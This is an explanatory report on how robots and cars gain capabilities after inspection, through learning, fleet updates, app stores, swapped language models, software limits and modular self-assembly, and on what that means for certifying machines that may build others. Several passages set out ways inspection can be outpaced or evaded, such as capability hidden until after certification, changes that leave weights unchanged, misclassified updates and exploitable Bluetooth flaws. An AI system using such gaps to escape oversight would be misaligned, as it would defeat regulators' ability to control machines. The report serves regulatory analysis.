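With learning, the average score in the first generation was as high as evolution alone reached after all 30 generations. But learning used 100 times as many tests, so Luo and colleagues also compared the two at equal numbers of tests. In one pair of runs with 30,000 tests each, evolution alone went through 199 generations, and its best robot scored 1.92. The run with learning used all its tests on its first 100 random bodies, one of which scored 31.90.

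At 150,000 tests, averaged over ten runs, the mean score was slightly higher with evolution alone, but the best robots with learning were still far ahead. Learning had widened the spread of scores in the population. An inspector who judged a production line by its average machine could therefore miss how strong the best ones had become, and the best ones matter most under a rule about which machines may build others.

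### Bodies that learn better

Luo and colleagues define the learning delta as a robot's score after learning minus its score before. The delta rose steadily over the 30 generations, and they saw no sign of a plateau, though they do not claim that it could rise forever.

Learning changed only the robots' programs, but it also affected which bodies evolved. Evolution alone produced flat bodies with few limbs, and its best robots had a core and hinges but no bricks. With learning, the bodies had more limbs and bricks and were more symmetrical. This is probably because the system chose parents by their scores after infancy. A body that started badly but learned to walk well would beat one that started well and improved little, so bodies that learned well became more common.

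A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Lamarck's Revenge*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) bred robots for a similar navigation task in two ways. In the Darwinian version, children inherited their parents' original programs. In the Lamarckian version, they inherited what their parents had learned. The team then kept the random bodies from the start of the experiment fixed and let only their programs evolve and learn. The learning delta hardly grew with fixed bodies, but with evolving bodies it was about 14 times as large in the Darwinian version and about 20 times as large in the Lamarckian one.

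This shows that most of the growth came from changes in the bodies, but not which kind of selection caused it. The fixed bodies were random, so the experiment compares selected bodies with unselected ones. A stricter test would breed a third group of bodies for their scores at birth, and only then let them learn. If their learning delta stayed small, selection on the score after learning would clearly be the cause.

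In both versions, the score at birth understated later performance by a margin that grew with each generation, even though newborns' scores also rose in the Lamarckian version. Lamarckian children started with better scores than Darwinian ones and still had more left to gain.

In the earlier worked example, every machine gained the same amount after inspection. The outcome can change if the gain grows with each generation. If the gain is 0.1 of a level in the first generation, 0.2 in the second, and so on, successive generations reach levels 4.1, 3.3, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8 by the time they would build, and the chain ends after seven generations and 254 products. If the gain instead starts at 0.12 and grows by 0.12 per generation, levels fall to 1.32 in the eighth generation and then rise. From the ninth generation on, each product gains more after inspection than the one level it lost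 when built, so it becomes stronger than its builder and the chain never ends. These figures are invented, and a walking score does not translate into a level of building ability. But an inspector who had watched only the first three or four generations would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

The gap between early and late scores in these simulations was a by-product of choosing parents by their performance after learning. The robots were too simple to plan a deception. Manufacturers could unintentionally produce the same gap by keeping only the designs that perform best after a few months with customers. How large the gap would be in practice is unknown, since both experiments used small simulated bodies and a single kind of task.

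### Inspection at birth and inspection after learning

An inspection at birth measures how well an inherited program runs a new body, while one at the end of infancy measures the best program the robot has found and so includes the learning delta. Under the Triangle of Life, a robot must pass the later inspection before it can become a parent. The lower-level rule could do the same by giving each product a fixed learning period, certifying it at the end, and forbidding it to build anything until then.

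Delaying the inspection makes it longer. In the 2021 experiment, scoring a robot at birth took 150 seconds of simulated time, while scoring 100 programs in three directions took a little over four hours. The inspector would also have to trust that the robot had practised, and that it had used the same learning method it would use later. The learning delta depends on the task, the method and the number of trials as well as the body, so measuring it on walking towards targets would show little about how quickly the robot could learn to use a tool.

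Inspection after learning gives an accurate score in the simulation because each robot stops learning when its infancy ends. A robot that keeps learning at work has no final score. Its certificate records only its score at inspection, so the rule would again miss later gains, now any made after infancy. A designer could prevent this by fixing the program's weights, the numbers that learning adjusts, at inspection, but the owner would lose every later improvement.

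### How a fleet learns together

Several robot companies are building systems to speed up those later improvements. In fleet learning, a company trains one shared control program on data from many working robots and sends the updated program back to all of them. The program is usually a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

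Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, tested fleet learning on 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AGIBOT. The robots had eight tasks. Four involved putting groceries on shelves or in coolers, and the other four were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which each take three to five minutes. The process runs as follows:

1. The team trains the shared program to imitate 337 hours of human demonstrations.
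2. It continues training on 652 hours of recordings, which include those demonstrations and also many failures. A second network, the critic, learns from them to estimate how promising a movement is in a given situation. The team adjusts the program towards movements that the critic rates highly.
3. Every robot receives the program and starts work on its assigned tasks. A person can take over when an attempt goes wrong. Each attempt earns 1 if it ends in success and 0 otherwise.
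4. After each attempt, the robot uploads the recording to a store that the whole fleet shares.
5. A central computer goes on training the critic and the program, using old recordings and new attempts in about equal parts.
6. After every 50 training steps, the computer sends the updated program to all the robots, which load it between attempts.

Steps 3 to 6 then repeat. In the four-hour experiment, the fleet collected about 60 hours of experience. In a separate eight-hour run, a finished attempt typically became available for training after 41 seconds, and an updated program typically reached a robot 38 seconds after its release.

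| Task | After imitation | After training on recordings | After fleet learning | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking shelves | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Correcting misplaced items | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Restocking a freezer | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Restocking an open cooler | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Brewing tea | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Making fruit juice | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
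| Mixing a cocktail | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Packing shoes | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Wang and colleagues describe the final average as a 95 per cent success rate, but the average combines two measures. The grocery scores are the share of attempts that succeeded. For the longer tasks, evaluators scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, giving 0.5 for a small flaw or a single retry. A score of 0.89 for tea therefore does not mean that 89 per cent of attempts ended with a properly served cup.

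Most of the improvement came before the fleet started work. Training on recordings raised the average score by 0.12, and the four hours of shared practice raised it by another 0.07. If an inspector had certified the robots just before they started work, only the 0.07 would count as gain after certification. That gain is still substantial, because it cut the average shortfall from a perfect score by more than half, and on the tea task the gain was 0.17.

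Practice does not help under every training method. When the team instead trained the program to imitate successful attempts and human corrections, the tea score fell from 0.64 to 0.60. An inspector therefore cannot assume that a robot will always improve as it learns, and it might later fail a test it has already passed.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety. An attempt at brewing tea scores 1 if the robot serves the tea, even if it was careless with the hot water. If certification were based on success rates, a robot's results could improve from month to month while it developed habits that a safety inspector would reject.

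Fleet learning also lets a robot gain ability from other robots' practice. Only three of the 16 robots practised making tea, but all of them received the program that those three helped to train. An inspector could not predict a robot's later gain from its own working history. A single examination of the shared program could cover the whole fleet if the program stayed the same for long enough. The whole-machine tests at UBTECH's Liuzhou plant take more than four hours, about as long as this entire experiment, so the program of a robot connected to such a fleet could change during those tests.

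AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's own account of the project, presents this constant change as the purpose of the system. It describes deployment as a training loop, whereas earlier systems treated it as the final step. It also describes future fleets that would learn in homes, shops and factories.

### Gains in reliability and speed

The project builds on an earlier AGIBOT system. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) connected ten robots to a central computer and gave them three hours to improve at restocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes. One shared program reached success rates between 0.94 and 0.98 on the three tasks. In a separate restocking test, one robot took 174 minutes to reach a success rate of 0.8, two took 127 and four took 72. So how quickly a robot improves after sale may depend on how many others its maker has sold, which testing that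 robot alone could not show.

The same study compared practice with more human demonstrations. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate of a program trained on half the available data from about 0.58 to 0.61. Three hours of practice raised the rate from 0.57 to 0.80. Pan and colleagues explain that people giving demonstrations cannot anticipate the particular mistakes a program will make once it is running, whereas practice exposes them. Inspectors face the same problem, because a standard test also samples situations that somebody thought of beforehand.

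*π*₀.₆* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method the American company Physical Intelligence uses that alternates between collecting experience and retraining. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a separate network learns to predict how many steps remain before success. Movements that bring the robot closer to success than expected carry the words "Advantage: positive" in the training data, and the others carry "Advantage: negative". The control program trains on both kinds. When the robot is working, the program always receives the positive label, so it produces movements like those that went with good results.

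RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Two of the more detailed results matter for inspection:

- On simple laundry, the first round of practice took the success rate above 90 per cent and the second mainly made the robot faster. An inspector who recorded only successes and failures would have missed most of what it gained in the second round.
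- On box assembly, successful attempts per hour fell after the first round and then rose to twice the original figure after the second. A check after one round would have suggested that practice was making the robot worse.

Practice can also remove a specific fault. The team set up a shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, the robot folded it correctly 97 per cent of the time. Removing a fault this way improves safety if the fault is dangerous. But practice could also remove a weakness that the designers of a certification scheme were counting on to keep a machine from building other machines.

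A newer method learns faster and trains on the robot itself. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a small network that adjusts the movements proposed by a large one. The large network stays fixed while the small one trains, with hundreds of updates a second. In one test, the robot practiced plugging in an Ethernet cable. After 15 minutes of practice data, which took two hours to collect because of resets and other overheads, half of the robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration in the data set. The median attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for a person operating the robot by remote control and 228 for the robot before practice.

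The people who taught the robot therefore did not set a limit on its speed. This kind of learning also does not require updates from a manufacturer's central computer, so a regulator who checked every update could still miss it.

### Evidence of new abilities

All of these robots got better at tasks they had already trained on. A more serious challenge to certification would be a robot that learned at work to do something it could not do at inspection. There is less evidence for this, and most of it concerns abilities the robots already had in a weak form.

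The clearest physical example comes from Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*. Their robots push objects around a table. During initial training, the model learns to predict d(o, g), the number of time steps left before the robot reaches a goal g, given the camera image o. When the robot practises, a frozen copy of the model provides the reward

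r = d(before, g) − d(after, g).

The robot earns 2 points if a movement reduces the predicted time to finish the task from 30 steps to 28, and loses 5 if the movement knocks the object off course and raises the prediction from 30 to 35. The system also uses this prediction to detect when the robot has succeeded. Nobody has to write a new scoring rule for each task, so one person can supervise several robots while they practise.

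The team used this method to have a robot practise pushing a banana. Its training data had contained only blocks, and a banana is harder to push because it tends to spin. In about eight hours, the success rate rose from about 63 per cent to about 85 per cent. The robot could already push the banana more often than not before it practised, so an inspector who tested it with one would have discovered the ability. But nobody can test every object a robot might meet, and the robot can practise with whichever ones its owner provides.

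Practice on some tasks can also improve performance on others. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, trained programs on sets of tasks in simulation and then tested them on other tasks. The programs improved on the unfamiliar tasks, and improved more when the training tasks were more numerous and varied. They also improved in new scenes and with new types of object. Here again, the programs had to succeed at least occasionally before training began, and the new tasks had to be related to the training tasks.

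One tested method leaves the control program unchanged and trains only a second network, called the critic. The program generates several possible movements, the critic rates them, and the robot carries out the one with the highest rating. An inspector who compared the program's weights before and after training would find them identical, even though the robot had improved. A rule that prohibits changes to a robot's weights therefore has to cover every network that influences the robot's choices.

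This transfer between tasks is a particular concern for fleet learning, where the range of tasks grows as companies sell robots to more kinds of customer. A robot inspected for kitchen work might get better at a factory task because other robots in the fleet had practised similar tasks. Korniak and colleagues chose their training rounds to resemble fleet learning, but nobody has yet shown how far the effect extends in a large commercial fleet.

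*Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes another way to carry experience from one task to the next. The robot keeps a shared library of skills. A person still has to teach it these skills, but it can combine them in sequences that the teacher never demonstrated. During practice, the robot interrupts an attempt, tries continuing with different skills from the library, and learns from what works. The library helped the robot improve on a new task with less additional teaching.

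Pan and colleagues found that programs with more initial training performed better both before and after practice. They concluded, more cautiously, that practice mainly refines skills a program already has, and they leave open whether a fleet could keep acquiring new skills without losing old ones. Their findings fit the other results reasonably well and suggest that an inspector could learn something about a robot's future performance from the breadth of its initial training, even without knowing what it will practise.

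A robot can gain a new ability just by becoming more reliable, if the job has many steps. Suppose that assembling a robot takes 100 steps, and that the machine doing it cannot recover from a mistake. If it succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, it will finish about one robot in 170 attempts. At 99 per cent it will finish more than one in three, and at 99.9 per cent about nine in ten. An inspector who saw the machine fail all day at 95 per cent might reasonably certify it as unable to build robots, but it could later become able to build them by making fewer mistakes in movements it already knew.

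Some robots already practise movements of this kind. Physical Intelligence tested its small network on tasks that included driving a screw three millimetres wide into a robot arm. The robot has to align the screwdriver to within a fraction of a millimetre while gripping it about 10 centimetres from the tip, so a small error in the wrist becomes a larger one at the screw. The robot could usually pick up the screwdriver before practice but struggled to align it. After practice, it drove more screws in the same time.

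## Humanoid robots and cars that receive new functions by software

A software download can add a function to a robot in minutes without changing the motors, joints or cameras that the inspector saw. Practice takes hours and mostly improves what the robot can already do. Owners of some humanoid robots can now choose new functions from a catalogue similar to a phone's app store.

### Motions that owners download

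The Chinese company Unitree shipped more humanoid robots in 2025 than any other firm. That December it began public testing of an online store where owners can download new motions for their robots, and in May 2026 it officially opened the store as UniStore. According to Liao (2025), in *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing*, an owner connects the robot to a phone app, chooses a motion, and taps once to send the control program from the cloud to the robot. The test version offered three motions: Funny Actions, Twist Dance and Bruce Lee, in which the robot performs the film star's martial art. CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* lists dancing, boxing and striding as motions available when the store officially opened.

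So far the motions are for entertainment, but Unitree is not their only source. Users can upload motions they have trained themselves, install motions from other users, and share recordings from real robots, which others can use to train new programs. eHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* mentions labour movements among the things people can share, so a motion for fitting two machine parts together could be distributed in the same way as a dance.

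The checks described in these three accounts concern only whether a motion will run. The Bruce Lee motion runs only on two versions of Unitree's G1 humanoid, and CnTechPost reports that the store works with the G1 and requires a minimum version of its system software. None of the accounts mentions anyone testing an upload for safety before strangers install it, or any limit on what a motion may do, though Unitree may review uploads without publicising it. Even so, an inspector would have to guess what other owners will upload to predict what a G1 will be able to do next year.

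The AI company Hugging Face has a similar store for its small Reachy Mini robot. Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* reports that the company had about 200 apps ready, that anyone can add more, and that an AI agent can write them on request. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, took under two hours to build an app that turns the robot into an office receptionist. Other apps make it a baby monitor or a cooking assistant.

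### One body under different language models

An inspector could find a downloaded motion because it is stored on the robot. But a robot can also take its commands from a language model on a distant server. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how much the choice of model matters. The firm, which tests AI models, had several of them control the same simulated G1, with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

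Each model had ten tasks: play a melody on a toy piano, deliver checkmate on a chessboard, add a number on an abacus, move a box to a shelf, load a dishwasher, load a washing machine, fit a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, pour water through a coffee dripper, water plants, and walk to a goal. For each task, the model first got five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then faced ten scored episodes with new rooms, lighting and task details, and started each one with a fresh copy of those files. Full success earned 100 points, and partial progress earned fewer.

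| Model in control | Average score | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The three best models succeeded 61, 43 and 41 times. The difference between 43 and 41 could easily be luck, but 61 is clearly higher, and the robot's body doesn't explain the gap. The models barely differed on some tasks. All of them walked the robot to its goal every time, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at the conveyor task, which resembles a step on an assembly line. If an inspector had tested the robot with a model that kept dropping the part, the owner could have made the result obsolete by switching models.

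The same thing happens with physical robots. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, which ran 16 tasks 30 times each on two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 valid attempts, and tied a knot in a rope, which was also a first. Learning by practice usually requires an occasional success to build on, but here a robot could do a task with no recorded successes because a company elsewhere had released a new model.

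Such jumps in capability have become more frequent. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot-control benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best program completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent over a year. It reached 43 per cent three months later.

The AI company Anthropic found in July 2026 that results also depend heavily on how a model connects to the robot. Models that had to drive the joints directly mostly failed, while models that supervised an already trained controller could complete real tasks. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four models used one shared control framework. The top two scored 76.28 and 75.99 per cent, and all four did worse than a specialised robot program at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one test a model recognised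 a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When the testers added a one-sentence hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

So an inspector who tests a G1 is testing a body together with a low-level controller, a language model, a set of notes and some instructions. The owner can replace everything except the body. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot and any device on the internet. It adds that slow responses and lower reliability still make the agents a poor choice for safety-critical work.

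### Hardware headroom

Headroom is the difference between what a machine's hardware could do and what its current software makes it do. For example, Tesla sold some cars with batteries of about 75 kilowatt-hours and used software to restrict them to about 60. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, Tesla temporarily removed the restriction so that owners could drive further from the storm.

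The limit of a robot's hardware seems like a good basis for its certified level, because new software doesn't change the maximum torque of its motors or the number of joints in its hand. If an inspector rated every robot at that limit, no update could take it above its certified level, and the chain of builders in the worked example would end on schedule.

That limit is hard to find because it depends on the best program anyone could ever write for the body. An estimate based on the best model available would have put XDOF's robots at 19.6 per cent, less than half of what they achieved two months later. An inspector could cautiously assume that any robot with two good hands can eventually assemble another robot, but this would put a G1 that dances in the same class as an industrial assembly machine.

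Manufacturers also misjudge how much new capability their hardware can support, and sometimes overestimate it. Tesla announced in 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. In 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that owners of an older generation of cars who had bought the software would need a new computer.

### How UN Regulation No. 156 handles an update

Car regulators have dealt with changes after sale for longer than robot regulators have. In most of the world outside North America, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and a later update could change a car so that it no longer matches the approved type. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), addresses this problem. It came into force in January 2021 and covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that accept software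 updates. According to the software company itemis, it applies both to updates made by cable in a workshop and to over-the-air updates, which reach the car through a network.

The process has six steps:

1. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's update process, including how the company records, tests and delivers software. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.
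2. The manufacturer gives the software of each regulated system an identifier, the RXSWIN, which ties that software to its approval. The testing company UL uses steering as an example. The identifier begins with RX79, because UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering, and continues with a number for the software version. An inspector can read it from the car.
3. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer works out whether it affects any approved system. It must also record whether the update adds, alters or switches on functions that the car did not have when the authority approved it.
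4. If the update does not affect an approval, the manufacturer may send it out and keep the record.
5. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority for an extension of the approval or a new one. The authority can ask for fresh tests, and the approved software gets a new identifier.
6. The manufacturer delivers the update with protection against tampering. If the installation fails, the car has to return to its previous version or to a safe state.

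A new radio menu would normally stop at step 4, but software that lets a car change lanes by itself would go on to step 5.

Updating cars already on the road is more complicated because national registration law applies to them as well as approval law. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) called on countries to harmonise their laws so that registered cars could receive updates that affect an approval. Regulators have since revised the regulation. Under a clarification of the revised version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a manufacturer that wants to update registered vehicles must first assign an identifier for every regulated system it assesses, unless it plans no software updates for that system.

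This is much stronger than anything documented for the robot stores. A named company is responsible for every official update, and someone outside the company has examined how it decides which updates need approval. But the manufacturer still makes the decision in step 3, and the authority does not see most updates before drivers receive them. The regulation also covers whether a car still meets the rules, not how capable it is, so an approved steering system could become far more skilful without breaching any rule.

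### Self-certification and recall in the United States

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then sell them without prior government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks vehicles once they are in use. If it or the manufacturer finds a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles, which means telling the owners and fixing the fault for free. No federal standard specifies how well a driver-assistance system must steer or how closely it must watch the driver, so a company can add such a system, without prior approval, to cars that people already own.

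Tesla has added functions by software since the beginning of its Autopilot system. In late 2014 it began fitting cars with a camera, a radar and ultrasonic sensors. About a year later, a software update switched on Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, so cars that people already owned could become partly automated overnight.

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot had crashed into parked emergency vehicles. It concluded that the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads. It sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver, so owners did not have to visit a workshop.

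The recall reached a very large number of cars quickly once Tesla agreed to it, but the investigation before it had taken more than two years. The repair was also incomplete. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation, partly because updated cars kept crashing. The agency noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), handles most of the driving while a person watches, and it has raised the same concerns. In *ETSC's Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council cited two open American investigations, one into cars running red lights. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a member of Congress has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works at all.

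### Tesla's approval in Europe

European authorities are supposed to approve a function before cars receive it, although approval has not always been hard to get. Dutch News' *Tesla's Autopilot "approved in Netherlands through loophole"* (2025) reports Swedish transport officials' claim that Tesla and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, "creatively interpreted" the rules to get Autopilot approved in 2015, when no clear rules for such systems existed.

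Full Self-Driving (Supervised) went through a longer examination. RDW gave it a provisional approval on 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026). RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work, including over 1,000 of its own test runs, more than 3,000 hours of testing and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW also says that European and American Teslas run different software, so results from one region do not apply to the other. Two otherwise identical cars can therefore have different capabilities depending on where their owners live.

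RDW still monitors the system, and for now requires reports monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres since the approval, without what RDW calls relevant incidents. This is reassuring about frequent faults, but the average is only about 600 kilometres per car. Europe typically has a few road deaths per billion kilometres driven, so 24 million kilometres is too few to reveal even a large increase in fatal crashes.

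Outsiders can do little to check RDW's work because it keeps commercially sensitive information confidential. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. The length of the review suggests that the pressure had limited success, but the emails show how much an authority's judgement matters when a manufacturer wants a function approved quickly.

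The Dutch approval uses an exemption for new technology that existing rules do not cover. Other member states may recognise the approval individually or vote to accept it for the whole European Union. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* notes that a vote in favour would also oblige the European Commission to begin adapting the rules. A function approved under an exemption could therefore help change the rules for later cars.

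Much of the dispute concerned speed. The approved system let drivers set it to exceed the legal limit by up to 50 per cent. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on member states to reject this and another speed function. Germany offered to vote in favour if Tesla renamed the system and cut the margin to 10 per cent.

Tesla asked RDW to approve both changes, and RDW agreed on 3 November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, adds that the margin returns to zero each time the car starts and that cars with Tesla's newer computer receive the change by over-the-air update.

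Finland recognised the Dutch approval a week later. Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026) reports that 12 of the 27 member states supported Tesla by late November. Approval across the Union needs at least 15 member states representing at least 65 per cent of its population. The vote has been delayed several times, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December 2026 as a possible date.

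### Limits that a manufacturer can remove

RDW decided that the November update did not require a change to the approval because the original conditions still applied. That is sensible for an update that makes a car more cautious, but it leaves in place an approval that accepted a 50 per cent margin, while the software now allows 10 per cent. It is unclear whether Tesla could restore the higher margin without a new approval. RDW would probably want to assess the change, and Germany would certainly object, but neither would physically prevent the car from receiving it.

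Any certificate that relies on a software limit has this weakness, because the manufacturer wrote the limit and usually holds the keys needed to remove it. Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to check whether removing the limit affects an approval, and to return to the authority if it does. American law lets the manufacturer remove many such limits before dealing with NHTSA. Neither system would apply to a robot company that promised its machines would never assemble other machines, though another law might cover robots.

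A dishonest manufacturer could also misclassify an update at step 3. The authority might discover this at its next audit or by testing a car, but not from the identifier alone, which would still match the approval because the manufacturer decides when to change it.

### Software that nobody approved

The identifier is no better at detecting intruders. It is only a label, and someone with full control of a car's computer might be able to change the program without changing the identifier. The regulation requires manufacturers to protect both against tampering, but protection can fail. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin showed that a person with physical access to a Tesla's entertainment computer could take control of it and unlock functions that owners normally have to buy, such as heated rear seats. They did not take over the driving system, but they showed that owners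 themselves have a reason to break a manufacturer's limits.

Robots may be easier targets. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several Unitree models, including the G1. An attacker within range could take full control of a robot, which could then find and take over others nearby. A harmful program could therefore spread between robots without anyone building a new one, so a rule about who may build which machines would not apply.

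Changes on a remote server are even harder to detect. If a car or robot gets its decisions from a model elsewhere, the operator can replace that model without changing any file on the machine. Regulators could require companies to register the remote model as part of the product, but a G1 owner can connect the robot to any model that will write code for it. Fleet learning would also make it harder to assess each update, as is expected under Regulation No. 156, because it can send out new programs within minutes.

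### Updates that lower capability

Updates also help regulators. Before cars could receive software remotely, a recall depended on owners bringing them to a workshop, and many never did. The 2023 recall and the November speed limit both restricted cars that people already owned. If an inspector discovered that a type of robot could assemble copies of itself, the manufacturer could remove the ability from every connected robot within a day. A machine that could not receive updates would keep the ability until it wore out or somebody tracked it down.

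The ability to correct machines after inspection is a strong reason not to ban updates. It also changes what certification has to achieve, since mistakes at inspection matter less. An authority might reasonably accept more uncertainty about a machine if it can reliably restrict that machine later.

This works reliably only if the machine is connected, its owner has not blocked the manufacturer, and the manufacturer still exists and is willing to act. Tesla had a strong incentive to lower its speed margin while it needed Germany's vote. A company with nothing to gain might resist for years, as companies often do in ordinary recalls.

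Timing matters even more for machines that build. If a restriction is two years late, it still has only one car to reach, but a robot that copies itself could have millions of descendants by then, all needing the update. An update also leaves in place the hands and motors that made the forbidden work possible, and the owner may have kept a copy of the old software.

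## Truss Link robots that grow by absorbing other robots

A modular robot, made of small units that can join and separate, can change its body as well as its software after an inspection. In July 2025, engineers at Columbia University reported in *Science Advances* that seven identical units had combined, step by step, into a robot that could do things none of them could do alone. The units did not change, so inspecting each one again would have given the same results.

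### A bar with magnetic ends

Each unit, called a Truss Link, is a bar that weighs 280 grams and measures 28 centimetres when fully contracted. Two motors, one for each end, can extend it to 43 centimetres, and it crawls like an inchworm by moving its ends in turn. It also holds batteries, a small computer and a Wi-Fi antenna. Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* names Geomag, a construction toy with magnetic sticks, as the inspiration.

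Each end of a bar contains a magnetic ball that turns freely inside a shell. When ends come close together, the balls rotate until they attract one another, so bars can join at almost any angle and more than two can meet at a point. Pulling two ends apart takes about 13.7 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.4 kilograms. A bar detaches by fully contracting one end, which draws the magnet back into its shell.

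*Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) defines its title phrase as robot growth that meets two conditions. First, the robot must grow using only its own abilities, with no active physical help except from robots made of the same components, so having a factory bolt on an arm would not count. Second, the robot may take in only energy and material from outside, and the material must come as robots or robot parts of the types already in use, which rules out picking up a drill.

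### From single bars to a robot with a walking stick

The team built a carpeted course 3.9 metres long, with slopes, a ledge and a weighted cardboard cylinder. Six bars started at the top, and a seventh lay further down. They went through four stages:

1. Three bars joined at one point to form a star, and the other three formed a triangle.
2. The triangle joined up with the star to make a flat diamond with a tail.
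3. The diamond crawled over the 30-centimetre ledge, folded against the cylinder and connected its tail to its tip. The six bars were now the edges of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base.
4. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh bar by toppling over, and then used it as a walking stick.

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes side-by-side tests of what each form could do that the previous one could not. The speeds below are each form's published step length divided by its published step duration on a ten-degree downward slope.

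| Form | Bars | What it adds | Speed (cm per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bar | 1 | Crawls forwards and backwards | 9.7 |
| Triangle | 3 | Steers around an obstacle | 2.3 |
| Diamond with tail | 6 | Crosses a 2.5 cm threshold with sloping sides | Not measured |
| Tetrahedron | 6 | Topples over a square-edged 2.5 cm beam | 10.9 |
| Tetrahedron with stick | 7 | Moves 66.5 per cent faster than without the stick | 18.2 |

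The robot with the stick takes shorter steps than the plain tetrahedron, but it takes one every 16 seconds instead of every 36. It also moves erratically, tending to turn away from the slope and slide sideways. The team left out footage in which a robot got stuck, so all these speeds are for successful crawling only.

These results would make it hard to assign each form a level. The triangle can steer but moves at about a quarter of the speed of a single bar, so a speed test would rank it below the bars it is made of. Counting bars doesn't work either, because the diamond and the tetrahedron have six each and only one can climb over the beam.

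### What formed under random commands

To see what the bars would do without a skilled driver, the team simulated six of them on the same course, with walls added to stop them falling off. The bars started at random positions in the same area as the physical ones and received random commands. Each of the 2,000 runs lasted 20 simulated minutes and could produce several shapes in turn.

The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of runs, and a star and a triangle existed at the same time in 9.2 per cent. Krywko (2025), in *Robots eating other robots*, reports that two stars formed in about 64 per cent and two triangles in 8.4 per cent. The tetrahedron never formed, and a tetrahedron with a stick could not have formed because it needs a seventh bar.

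At least 79 per cent of the runs that produced a diamond must have done so without the star and triangle that the physical robots used. A safety rule that blocked the demonstrated route would not have stopped most of these runs.

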